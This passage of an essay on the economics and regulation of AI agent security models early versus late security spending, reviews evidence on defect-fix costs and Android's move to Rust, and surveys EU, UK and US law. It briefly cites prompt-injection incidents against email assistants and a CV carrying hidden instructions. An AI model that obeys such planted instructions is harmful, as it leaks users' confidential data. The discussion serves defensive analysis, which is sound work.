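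The study supports limiting what agents may do, and it makes a good case for secure defaults. The researchers mostly used the recommended settings, because few users know enough to choose stricter ones. They did not measure how much the missing protections would reduce usefulness. An honest user should lose almost nothing if logs can't be erased and one user's secrets are kept from another. Giving each tool only the information it needs is harder, because these agents work by passing the results of each step to the next. Their makers would have to change the basic loop that all the existing skills depend on.

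## Is security cheaper to build in early than to add later?

According to the 2023 guidelines, investing in security early would prevent costly redesigns later. OpenClaw and similar agents would need such a redesign. Early security still isn't necessarily cheaper, because it has its own costs and the attack may never come.

### A model with invented numbers

Suppose a firm is about to launch an email assistant. Securing it first costs c in engineering and d in business lost through the delay. If the firm launches now and secures the product later, there is a probability p that someone attacks successfully before the fix. The attack causes a loss L and forces a redesign that costs r. On average, waiting costs

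p(L + r)

and early security is cheaper whenever c + d is less than that.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that c + d is $2 million, p is 0.2, L is $20 million and r is $1 million. The expected cost of waiting is then 0.2 × $21 million, or $4.2 million, more than twice the cost of early security. Waiting would have the lower expected cost only if the chance of an attack were below about 9.5 per cent.

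Suppose the firm bears a tenth of the loss, while its customers and the people whose mail leaks bear the rest. Waiting costs the firm 0.2 × (2 + 1), or $0.6 million. The firm saves $1.4 million by launching early, but everyone together loses $2.2 million.

The cost of the redesign, r, hardly affects the first calculation. If r were zero, waiting would still cost $4 million. But r matters a great deal to the firm that bears a tenth of the loss, because early security becomes worthwhile for that firm too if the redesign costs more than $8 million. So if late fixes really cost many times more than early ones, self-interest might be enough to make firms act early.

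The model overstates the benefit of early security by assuming that the early work removes the risk. If the work only halves p, the firm pays $2 million and still faces an average loss of $2.1 million, for a total of $4.1 million, compared with $4.2 million for waiting. This could easily happen with a filter that adaptive attackers soon learn to beat. But a firm that intends to redesign the product anyway will pay r whether or not anyone attacks, which raises the cost of waiting to $5 million.

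### The hundredfold claim

Software engineers have long taught that mistakes cost far more to fix when they are found late. In one popular version, an error that costs 1 unit to correct during design costs 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing, and 60 to 100 after release. Security vendors use such figures to sell tools for finding flaws early. Synopsys' *Cost to fix bugs during each SDLC phase*, for example, cites the "Systems Sciences Institute at IBM".

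*Rubric*, an online note on the history of these ratios, traces them to IBM course notes from 1981. The IBM institute was a training programme for the company's staff, and there is no sign that it did the research itself. If project data behind the ratios ever existed, they date from 1981 or earlier.

Another much-cited chart has a similar history. According to *Diseased disciplines*, later writers reproduced it with its axes effectively swapped, so it showed something different from the original. The chart's author had also admitted in an earlier article that the study had not accurately recorded how long fixes took, and had filled in averages from other studies.

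*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the literature and found that nearly every citation led back to a 1981 textbook by the engineer Barry Boehm. Boehm's data came from large systems of the 1970s at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies. In one later table of nine supposed studies, only Boehm's contained real project data, and four of the others were fictitious examples.

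The evidence on whether defects cost more to fix later is mixed. Engineers at Toshiba and IBM reported that defects in large projects cost more than 100 times as much to fix after delivery, but they did not release the data. NASA's Johnson Space Center found that certain non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours to fix late in the project.

### What 171 projects showed

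Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, including banking systems, web portals and medical devices. The developers timed their own work to the minute. For each defect, they recorded the stage at which it entered the product and the stage at which they removed it. The researchers divided the time spent on each removal task by the number of defects it dealt with, then compared defects that had entered at the same stage but remained in the product for different lengths of time.

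The table gives the median time per defect in minutes.

| Where the mistake entered | Removed in the first review | Removed in integration testing | Removed in system testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 14 | 13 |

Fix times varied so widely that most of these differences were not statistically significant. The one clear increase was threefold, which is worth avoiding but far below a hundredfold. Mistakes made in planning took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 minutes once developers were testing individual pieces of code.

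The study's most serious limit for security is that its data stop before release, and attackers usually don't see a product until it is released. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies reported steep increases well before release, while theirs found none. Their study also did not separate serious defects from trivial ones, and about a quarter of the fixes were to documentation. The median project lasted 61 days with a team of six. All the teams used a process built around early reviews, so a less disciplined company might get worse results. Two of the researchers worked for the organization that developed that process.

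Menzies and colleagues acknowledge that bad early decisions about a system's basic architecture may still be too expensive to change. The security agencies have this kind of decision in mind. The study is good evidence against the claim that changes always cost more later, but it provides little evidence about the cost of separating strangers' mail from confidential files in a finished assistant.

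Some indirect evidence suggests that design flaws take longest to fix. Computer Things' *I \*\*\*\*ing hate Science* (2021), a newsletter essay that is scathing about most research in this area, mentions Dewayne Perry's analysis of bugs that took six days or more to fix. These tended to involve features that interacted badly or a whole system that ran too slowly, and both problems are easier to catch during planning. EchoLeak also came from features that interacted badly.

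Research at the software company SAP, summarised in *Towards an Improved Understanding of Software Vulnerability Assessment Using Data-Driven Approaches* (2022), identified 65 factors that affect how much effort it takes to fix a security flaw. The component that contained the flaw predicted repair times better than the type of flaw did. To estimate r, a firm therefore has to know what else depends on the part that needs changing, not just that the problem is, say, a prompt injection.

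The ratios also leave out the cost of finding mistakes. ACCU's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* dismisses the claims of enormous multiples as "hand waving" and points out that finding a mistake early can cost more than finding it late. People who would never read a requirements document may be willing to try a running program, and in the model their reluctance to read the document raises c.

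### Android's change of language

Google's Android provides better evidence for early choices. Many serious flaws in programs written in C and C++ are memory errors, in which the program reads or writes memory it is not supposed to use. Before a program runs, Rust, a newer language, rejects most code that could cause these errors. Google's developers started writing new parts of Android in Rust and concentrated on preventing flaws in new code.

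*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory errors fell below 20 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 for the first time, compared with the industry's usual figure of about 70 per cent. A share can also fall because other kinds of flaw become more common, so the density of memory flaws is a useful second measure. Android's C and C++ code has historically contained about 1,000 memory vulnerabilities per million lines. In about 5 million lines of Rust, the Android team had found one, which it fixed before release.

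The Rust figure is based on a single flaw, and people have had less time to look for flaws in the newer code. But even fifty undiscovered flaws would leave Rust about a hundred times better.

Using Rust, the safer language, did not slow delivery. Rust changes needed about 20 per cent fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25 per cent less time in review. For medium and large changes, developers undid Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes. Vander Stoep compared only changes by Google's own Android developers, many of whom write both languages, to reduce the chance that the results reflected a difference in skill between two groups.

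The comparison isn't a controlled experiment. Developers may have picked Rust for tasks that suited it, and the figures leave out the cost of training people and preparing Android for a second systems language. Vander Stoep suspects that review time fell between 2023 and 2024 because the team had gained experience, which implies that the first users of Rust were slower. Still, the comparison shows that d can become negative once a team has learned the safer method. Vander Stoep concedes that security improvements have usually meant extra process, slower performance or delayed features.

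Building security in early can also mean starting with the new components of an existing product. Android was already mature when its developers began writing new components in a safer language, and they left the old code in place. A company with an insecure email assistant could do something similar by building its next feature on a safer design, without replacing everything at once.

### Microsoft's pause

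Microsoft delayed work on Windows when it changed its policy after the Gates memo of 2002. According to Scott Shapiro's book *Fancy Bear Goes Phishing*, quoted by the national security website Lawfare, 8,500 employees stopped developing Windows features while security engineers spent two months retraining staff. If all 8,500 stopped for the full two months, Microsoft gave up about 1,400 person-years of work, plus any lost sales.

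Lawfare credits the overall drop in computer systems' vulnerability partly to Microsoft's changes and partly to the layered defences that a growing security industry was selling at the time. Android's figures are more useful for estimating the benefit of building security in early, because they compare two ways of writing the same product in the same years. Microsoft's experience is better evidence of how much a company may have to spend when it starts late.

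### Repairing an AI system

Much of an AI system is ordinary code, including the tools, the permission checks and the software that passes requests between them. Android's lesson applies fairly directly to these parts. Like Rust, the restricted form of Scala that Odersky and colleagues gave their agents relies on the compiler to reject unsafe programs, in this case ones that might leak a secret. The model itself has no equivalent protection, because developers can't write prompts in a language whose compiler would reject a stranger's instructions.

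Published repair times suggest that even the simplest fixes are not especially quick. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) tracked flaws in Model Context Protocol servers, which are programs that supply AI models with tools through a common standard. These flaws let untrusted input reach an operation that can do damage. The flaws that maintainers fixed took an average of 37.3 days to repair after the first public report. Unfixed flaws had been open for an average of 92.3 days when the researchers stopped counting, so their eventual repair times will be longer. The maintainers treated 33 of the 53 cases as a high priority and never responded to three.

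A company that runs the assistant on its own servers can update every customer at once, but it still has to work out what to change, which can give attackers months to find the same flaw. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak and about five to fix the earlier Copilot flaw. ShadowLeak in ChatGPT took less than two months. Comparing these times with the 37-day average does not show which kind of flaw is harder to fix, because these flaws were reported privately to large companies, while the average covers public reports to the maintainers of much smaller programs.

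Retraining can be about as fast. OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025 and by December had shipped an agent newly trained to resist prompt injection. But OpenAI expects to repeat the process indefinitely. The firm in the model would then pay r in every round, and each time it would have to test whether the retrained AI had lost some other ability or protection.

A new architecture could offer a more lasting repair, but it would change what the product does. CaMeL's policy checks, for example, cut the number of banking tasks it completed by almost half. A bank that starts with the stricter design never gets used to the missing functions. If its supplier imposes that design two years after launch, the change will break work that staff already hand to the assistant. The supplier's redesign cost then includes handling complaints and losing contracts, as well as the engineers' time.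 The agencies' warning about costly redesigns is plausible for AI, but it still lacks a figure because companies seldom publish how long such a change took or what it cost.

### Will AI make late repair cheap?

Jen Easterly, the former head of CISA, gave a reason to expect r to fall. Her Foreign Affairs essay *The End of Cybersecurity* (2025) argues that the United States has a software quality problem rather than a cybersecurity problem. Most break-ins exploit well-known kinds of defect, many of which survive in decades-old code. Companies have left that code alone because rewriting it securely took too much time and money. Easterly thinks AI can change this and could end cybersecurity as people now know it, but she warns that attackers are adopting AI too and that time to act is running out.

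Easterly has since made the same case to financial firms. FIA's *Easterly AI and quantum are reshaping cyber risk* reports her view that AI may have its biggest effect by updating the old code beneath critical infrastructure. In SC Media's *Expert says AI could make cybersecurity teams obsolete*, she predicted that breaches could become uncommon if people build, deploy and govern the AI securely. That condition matters because an AI agent that rewrites other people's software has a great deal of access.

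The first half of the prediction, about finding flaws, came true quickly. *Scaling Intelligence* (Nguyen) recounts that by April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, in every major operating system and browser. By September software makers were issuing patches in unprecedented numbers. On his blog, Schneier on Security (2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier called this a good example of AI helping defenders more than attackers. He expects the number of vulnerabilities discovered to keep rising as the models improve, then to fall as they run out of flaws to find.

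However, each patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Schneier notes that AI is good at working backwards from a patch to an attack, so customers now have to install patches "immediately". Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* quotes the NCSC's estimate that some steps in an attack now take minutes instead of weeks. AEI's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a warning* describes how attackers can now immediately exploit the old technical debt of companies that planned to ship fast and patch later, but often never patched.

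The two effects pull the model in opposite directions. AI repair lowers r and shortens the time a flaw stays open, while AI attacks raise the rate at which someone finds and uses it. If attacks arrive at a steady rate, p depends only on that rate multiplied by the time the flaw is open. Should attackers and defenders both become ten times faster, p stays at 0.2. If attackers become ten times faster and defenders only twice as fast, the exposure is five times greater, and

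p = 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

Waiting then costs about $14 million instead of $4.2 million. Even a free redesign would reduce that by less than $1 million, because most of the cost is the loss from the attack. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but they show that cheap repairs help mainly when they are made before an attack.

In late September, Martin wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that patches had reached record rates since June without a comparable rise in attacks. Attackers may have been slow to adopt the new tools, or the patches may have worked. It may also be too soon to tell. On 1 December, the NCSC published a warning titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

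### Why defenders can't copy attackers

In September, the NCSC's Dave Chismon explained why repair might lag behind. *One does not simply defend agentically* (NCSC, 2026) opens with the researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker's agent can tell whether its exploit worked and try again if it didn't. A defender's agent often can't tell whether it has succeeded, because nothing visible happens when, for example, a new firewall rule prevents a break-in.

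Defenders also work on systems that people are using. Martin reports Chismon's example of a patch that takes down the network that staff use to work remotely. This may look much the same as an attack to a company's board, so a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. Chismon concluded that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". The NCSC suggests that defenders judge each automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility, and begin with low-risk tasks such as summarising intelligence for human analysts.

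Some security vendors think Chismon overstates the difference. In Global Security Mag's *"AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders", UK official warns*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs points out that a careless attacking agent can expose its operator to arrest. Engineers whose agent breaks a network may face discipline or a lawsuit, but usually not arrest. Krell suggests that companies approve classes of small, reversible repairs in advance. This would help with changing a password or blocking an address, but much less with redesigning an assistant, which is neither small nor easy to reverse once customers have moved to the new version.

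Easterly accepts that fixing flaws is harder than finding them. In a later analysis of Project Glasswing, she wrote that the long-term goal must be "to use AI to move security to the point of creation" (quoted in Paranj, *The Aftermarket She Diagnosed is the Aftermarket She Prescribed*). Paranj objects that Glasswing does the opposite, because it finds flaws after the software has shipped. CERIAS (2026), a security research centre at Purdue University, similarly complains that AI tools are good at finding flaws in software that nobody should have released. It adds that much of what these tools flag is faulty code with no bearing on security.

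Paranj's more useful point is that a model reading source code won't find a danger that isn't in the code. The procurement agent, for example, had too much access but no bug for Mythos to find. An AI could still check permissions against a rule, but someone has to choose the rule, and that is easiest before other people's work depends on the access.

Chismon's argument is more hopeful about testing before launch. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the NCSC sees less risk when defenders use attackers' techniques to test applications before they go live and pass the flaws to developers. At that stage, a working exploit confirms a flaw as clearly for the defender as for an attacker, and a failed repair doesn't interrupt anyone's business. AI therefore makes early security cheaper as well as late repair, and companies can use it with the fewest restrictions before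 launch.

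## Will developers put security first unless the law makes them?

Making testing before launch cheaper helps only if the developer has a reason to test. A firm that bears a tenth of the loss from an attack can gain by launching early, even when society as a whole loses. Many software companies are probably in roughly that position.

### Why insecure products sell

*Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson (not the Anderson who wrote the 1972 Air Force study), argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. Cash machines were one example. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof was on the customer, and meeting it was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud.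 American banks had much less fraud despite spending less on security, because they spent the money more effectively.

The comparison covers only four countries, and their banks surely differed in other ways. But it is unusual in showing what happened when the same kind of product came under different rules about who pays.

Anderson's second argument is about buyers and uses the economist George Akerlof's model of the used-car market. Suppose there are 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer with even odds of getting either will pay $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain, and once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000. An email assistant that keeps strangers' messages away from confidential files is like the good car. It costs more to build and answers some questions worse,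 and buyers can see the worse answers in a sales demonstration but not the added security.

Developers also gain a large advantage by releasing early, because software markets tend to end up with one dominant firm. This happens because software becomes more useful as more people adopt it, costs a lot to write but almost nothing to copy, and is expensive to abandon. Anderson therefore considered the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational.

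A firm trying to dominate its market also has to attract other companies to build on its product, and strict security makes their work harder. Windows NT had access controls, but most applications ran with an administrator's privileges, which made the controls largely irrelevant. For this reason, Anderson doubted that the small, checkable core Schell had wanted would arrive soon. The makers of agents such as OpenClaw are also tempted to relax security, since a skill is easier to write if the agent gives it access to everything.

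Finally, some of the harm falls on strangers. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian, who observed that people might happily spend $100 on anti-virus software to protect themselves, but are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop criminals using their computers to attack Amazon.

Some of this applies less well to AI than to Windows. A firm that rents a model can replace it fairly easily, so no model developer has the hold on customers that Microsoft had in 2001. An assistant built into a company's office software is harder to leave, however. In the used-car model, the seller knows which cars are bad, but the maker of an AI assistant often doesn't know how it will respond to the next attack. Forcing makers to disclose what they know would therefore only partly solve the problem.

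### Could the market do it anyway?

Opponents of new laws argue that reputation, large customers and insurers put enough pressure on developers. No law made Microsoft put security ahead of new features in 2002. A bank can refuse to buy an AI assistant until the maker separates strangers' mail from confidential files. If the maker runs the same version for every customer, small ones such as dental practices get the safer design too.

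Reputation pushes developers to put security first only when customers find out about a breach and know whom to blame. Victims of an attack like EchoLeak would notice almost nothing. Large customers also demand less security than they could. According to Anderson, managers often knowingly buy inferior products from well-known suppliers because they won't be fired for it if things go wrong. A bank may also settle for stricter settings on its own account, which don't protect smaller customers such as a dental practice.

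Insurers have a more direct interest, because they pay for a policyholder's losses. The insurance industry already runs laboratories that test equipment for its members, and an insurer could charge more to cover a company whose agent can send email unsupervised. But it needs a record of past claims to set that price, and the best-known prompt injections, EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, were found by researchers and caused no known losses. An insurer's interests may also differ from those of the people whose data is at risk. Anderson notes that medical payment systems funded by insurers fail to protect patients' privacy whenever it conflicts with the insurers' wish to collect information.

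Binance, which promised to cover its users' losses from the theft, had a very strong financial reason to be careful, yet its controls were loose. Market pressure did not prevent that. Legal liability might not have either, since the company was already going to pay and incentives help only if managers recognise the risk in time.

### The record of voluntary promises

In 2024, CISA invited software makers to sign a voluntary public pledge on secure design. The Record's *These major software firms took CISA's secure-by-design pledge* lists its seven goals. Signatories would expand the use of *multi-factor authentication* (a second proof of identity besides a password) and eliminate default passwords and entire categories of vulnerability. They would also get more customers to install patches, publish a policy for people who report flaws, add detail to their vulnerability reports, and give customers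 more information about intrusions.

CISA let each company decide how to meet the pledge's goals and how to demonstrate progress. A company could act on all its products, or pick a few and publish a plan for the others. Six months in, signatories told The Record that they had made significant improvements. Jack Cable, who worked on the pledge at CISA, told The Record that it let companies make "incremental security improvements at a greater speed". He also said that officials would not remove signatories that fell behind.

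CISA counted 68 companies in the programme at the start and later more than 250. *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), a blog post by the security vendor Bright Defense, puts the number at 367 by July 2026 and recommends the list to buyers as a starting point for questioning suppliers. The list is a weak signal of quality because no company can be removed from it. Buyers would learn more from the company statements collected in CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports*. The data company Snowflake, for instance, announced that it would block password-only sign-ins by November 2025, a promise customers can check.

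These reports don't show how much the pledge itself achieved, because the companies wrote them and some might have made the same changes anyway. The goals were also written for ordinary software. A company could eliminate default passwords, publish its disclosure policy and still ship an assistant that puts a stranger's email in the same prompt as payroll data. The goal of eliminating categories of vulnerability could in principle include prompt injection, but no signatory knows how to eliminate it.

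Surveys of the companies that use AI are more encouraging. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook*, the share of organisations with a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment rose from 37 per cent in the 2025 edition to 64 per cent in the 2026 edition. The rise came before the EU's design duties for software applied, although companies may have been preparing for them. The figures are self-reported, and a process could be anything from a week of adversarial testing to a cursory questionnaire. The survey also measured how cautious buyers are more than how cautious developers are.

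### What European law requires

In the later essay *Security Economics*, Anderson reported that economic arguments about security had started to affect policy. The European Union has since gone furthest in turning them into law. Its *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers connected devices and software, the AI Act covers AI systems and models, and a new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for people harmed by defective products. Their duties start on different dates.

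| Law | Who has to comply | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting | Makers of software and connected devices | 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: design and updates | The same makers | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act: protection of the most capable general-purpose models | Their developers | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act: Article 15, for listed high-risk uses such as recruitment | Providers of those systems | 2 December 2027 |
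| AI Act: Article 15, for high-risk AI in regulated products | Providers of those systems | 2 August 2028 |
| Product Liability Directive | Makers of products, including software | Products put on the market from 9 December 2026 |

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to making the 2023 guidelines compulsory. A manufacturer has to assess the cybersecurity risks of its product and take the results into account from planning through to maintenance. It has to ship the product with a secure default configuration, limit the ways an attacker could get in, and reduce the damage if one does. The product may process only the data it needs. Security updates must be free and, where applicable, install automatically unless the user opts out. The manufacturer must provide them for at least five years, or for as long as people are likely to use the product if that is shorter. A company that breaks the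 main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Even this law does not go as far as Easterly, who put security ahead of everything else. Its general duty is to provide "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks", which leaves as much room for judgement as the guidelines do. One stricter requirement, where it applies, forbids makers to put a product on the market with known exploitable vulnerabilities, however close the launch date.

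The rule against selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities is harder to apply to a language model than to a faulty line of code. Everyone who sells an email assistant knows that a stranger's message might hijack it. If that general weakness counts as a known exploitable vulnerability, hardly any such assistant could legally be sold. Regulators will probably apply the rule to specific flaws instead, such as the one in the Teams service that let data out in the EchoLeak attack, and leave the general weakness to the maker's risk assessment. No court can have ruled on this yet, because the duty does not apply until December 2027.

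The act may also not cover some assistants. It covers an app and those of the maker's servers that the app needs to work. It doesn't cover a cloud service that isn't part of such a product, but a separate EU directive on network security covers the provider if the firm is at least medium-sized. Two assistants with the same weakness could therefore come under different laws because one is an app and the other is a website.

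NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that the duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents took effect on 11 September. Before then, companies disclosed vulnerabilities mainly through voluntary schemes, as Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) point out in *Get Ready*. When a maker learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it now has 24 hours to send a first warning and 72 hours to send details. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. For severe incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due a month after the detailed notification. These duties also cover products already on sale.

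Six days before the reporting duty began, ComplexDiscovery reported that the EU's reporting platform had no published web address and that companies would have to fill in every report by hand. The platform opened on time, according to the independent guide *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026) from cyberresilienceact.eu. ComplexDiscovery also noted that the article on penalties was not among those that took effect early. On a plain reading, a company that fails to report faces no fine under the act before 11 December 2027.

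**The AI Act** is more specific about attacks on models but applies its main security rule to fewer systems. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them resilient against outsiders who try to change how they are used, what they produce or how well they perform. Where appropriate, providers must guard against poisoned training data, poisoned components, and inputs designed to make the model err. The article doesn't mention prompt injection, but the broader wording seems to cover it. The rule wouldn't apply to an ordinary email assistant, but a system that scores job applications is high-risk, so the provider in David C's example would have to deal with the candidate who hides instructions in a CV.

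These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) dates the change to 27 July. The official reason was that delays in producing technical standards and guidance and in setting up national authorities would have made compliance much more expensive.

The postponed rules also give companies that want to avoid the new requirements a reason to launch early, a practice security agencies complain about. A provider that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the deadline can keep selling it afterwards without meeting those requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The Cyber Resilience Act has a similar exemption from its design duties. These exemptions may not last long for AI products, because developers change the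 products so often.

EU security duties have applied to the most capable general-purpose models since 2025. Claims Journal's *AI Models With Systemic Risks Given Pointers on Complying With EU Rules* (2025) says developers must evaluate the model, test it with attacks, report serious incidents, and protect it adequately against theft and misuse. Under the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the article on fines did not apply until August 2026.

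The Product Liability Directive allows claims after harm has occurred. A claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that software now counts as a product, including software used over the internet, and that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Courts must consider cybersecurity when they decide whether a product was defective. Manufacturers remain liable for a defect that appeared after the sale if a missing security update caused it, and a hacker's involvement doesn't reduce their liability. Reed Smith adds that companies cannot exclude this liability by contract.

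Anderson's cash machine example supports this change, which moves some losses from the victim to the party best able to prevent them. But only individuals can claim, not companies. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) lists the newly recoverable harms as medically recognised psychological injury and the destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use exclusively for work. If a hijacked assistant wipes someone's family photographs, that person may have a claim. If it sends a company's contracts to a competitor, the company has no claim under the directive, and employees whose salary details were in the same folder probably have none either, because their data was not destroyed or corrupted.

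Each member state must also pass a national law to put a directive into effect. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reported that by June 2026 ten member states had published drafts and only Hungary had passed its law. On 4 December, five days before the deadline, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not published a draft, though its government said it would meet the deadline. Victims in countries that miss the deadline may have to sue under the old rules for a while.

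The EU had planned a separate AI liability law, which might have filled some of these gaps, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) describes the result as a shift from liability after harm to compliance in advance.

### Britain's standard and America's states

In January 2025 the British government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI. The European standards body ETSI used the code as the basis for a technical specification and then for a European standard, EN 304 223. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard back to both the code and the 2023 guidelines. According to CADE, a civil society project, national standards organisations reviewed and approved the standard, which they had not done for the earlier specification. ETSI released the standard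 in December 2025 and announced it the following month.

ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes the organisation's AI security standard as the first global standard to set minimum security requirements across the whole life of an AI system, but following it is voluntary. In EU law, a company that follows an officially recognised "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the legal requirement behind it. The Estonian catalogue's entry for ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) lists no directive or regulation, so following this standard does not appear to give a company that protection. A buyer can still write compliance into a contract as a condition of the sale.

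British liability law may yet change. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, proposed treating software and AI systems as products under no-fault liability rules. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and The Legal 500 expects a final report late that year. The government will decide whether to legislate only after that report.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, goes beyond the general duty of "reasonable" security. It requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect the weights of unreleased models from tampering and theft. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws mostly require developers to write down their own precautions and follow them, and they do not help a company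 whose email assistant follows instructions from strangers.

### Objections to binding rules

The most obvious complaint comes from small firms, which lack the compliance departments of their large competitors. A six-person start-up that sells an email assistant as an app will have to write a risk assessment, list its software components, prepare technical documentation and keep it for at least ten years. EU lawmakers accepted part of the objection. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, small firms are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline, and authorities must consider a firm's size when they set other fines. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act also let all small and medium-sized providers of high-risk systems use a simplified form of quality management that was previously limited to the very smallest.

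Exempting small firms completely would be hard to defend, because a six-person company's assistant reads the same kinds of secrets as Microsoft's. It would be better to require more of component suppliers. If a product is meant for use inside other products, the act requires its maker to give the companies that build on it the information they need to comply. This could save a start-up a good deal of work if the information is useful.

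A more serious worry is that companies will complete a checklist and stop there. Anderson saw this happen with the *Common Criteria*, an international scheme for evaluating product security. Vendors paid for their own evaluations, so they could choose whichever evaluator asked the fewest questions. Anderson worked on about half a dozen disputed cases, and the scheme had not proved satisfactory in any of them. A certificate could even harm users, because a court might be less willing to order a company that had one to hand over its documents.

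The Cyber Resilience Act is open to the same criticism. For most products, the manufacturer can assess its own product and declare that it complies. Browsers, operating systems and other products listed as "important" go through a stricter procedure, which would cover an AI browser such as Atlas but not an ordinary email assistant. Two features of European law should help, because under them good paperwork won't protect a company whose product turns out to be dangerous. Authorities can carry out sweeps of a whole category of product, and inspectors may buy the products under a false identity. Under the liability directive, courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses.

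Legislators might also write today's practice into law just before researchers show that it doesn't work. If a law had required every assistant to use a filter that stopped all known prompt injections, companies might have bought PIGuard, which adaptive attackers later beat. The EU tried to avoid this with "objective-oriented and technology-neutral" rules, which set goals for manufacturers and leave the method open.

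Flexible rules also have a drawback, because companies can't tell what "appropriate" requires until someone writes the detailed standards. Those standards were late, which delayed the high-risk rules by about sixteen months. Firm rules look safer for the more stable parts of security. The principle of least privilege has held up since 1975, and a requirement that an agent's logs can't be erased will probably still make sense in five years.

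Finally, some fear that strict rules will let foreign rivals take the market, a fear that also lies behind Washington's innovation-first policy. It is largely misplaced inside Europe, because the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A Chinese or American developer that sells there has the same duties as a French one. The objection is stronger in other markets, where a European firm that has paid for a safer design competes with firms that haven't. The fear has already had a political effect. Micallef Grimaud links the withdrawal of the AI liability law to European doubts about over-regulation after the United States turned towards deregulation.

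None of these laws would have stopped Operation Snowball, because a duty on the maker of an email assistant does not bind a criminal who wants the system to do harm.

It is too early to know whether the European rules make products safer. The reporting duty has applied for less than three months, the design duties have not begun, and the first products under the new liability regime go on sale in December 2026. The Commission must assess the reporting platform by September 2028 and complete its first evaluation of the whole Cyber Resilience Act by 11 December 2030.
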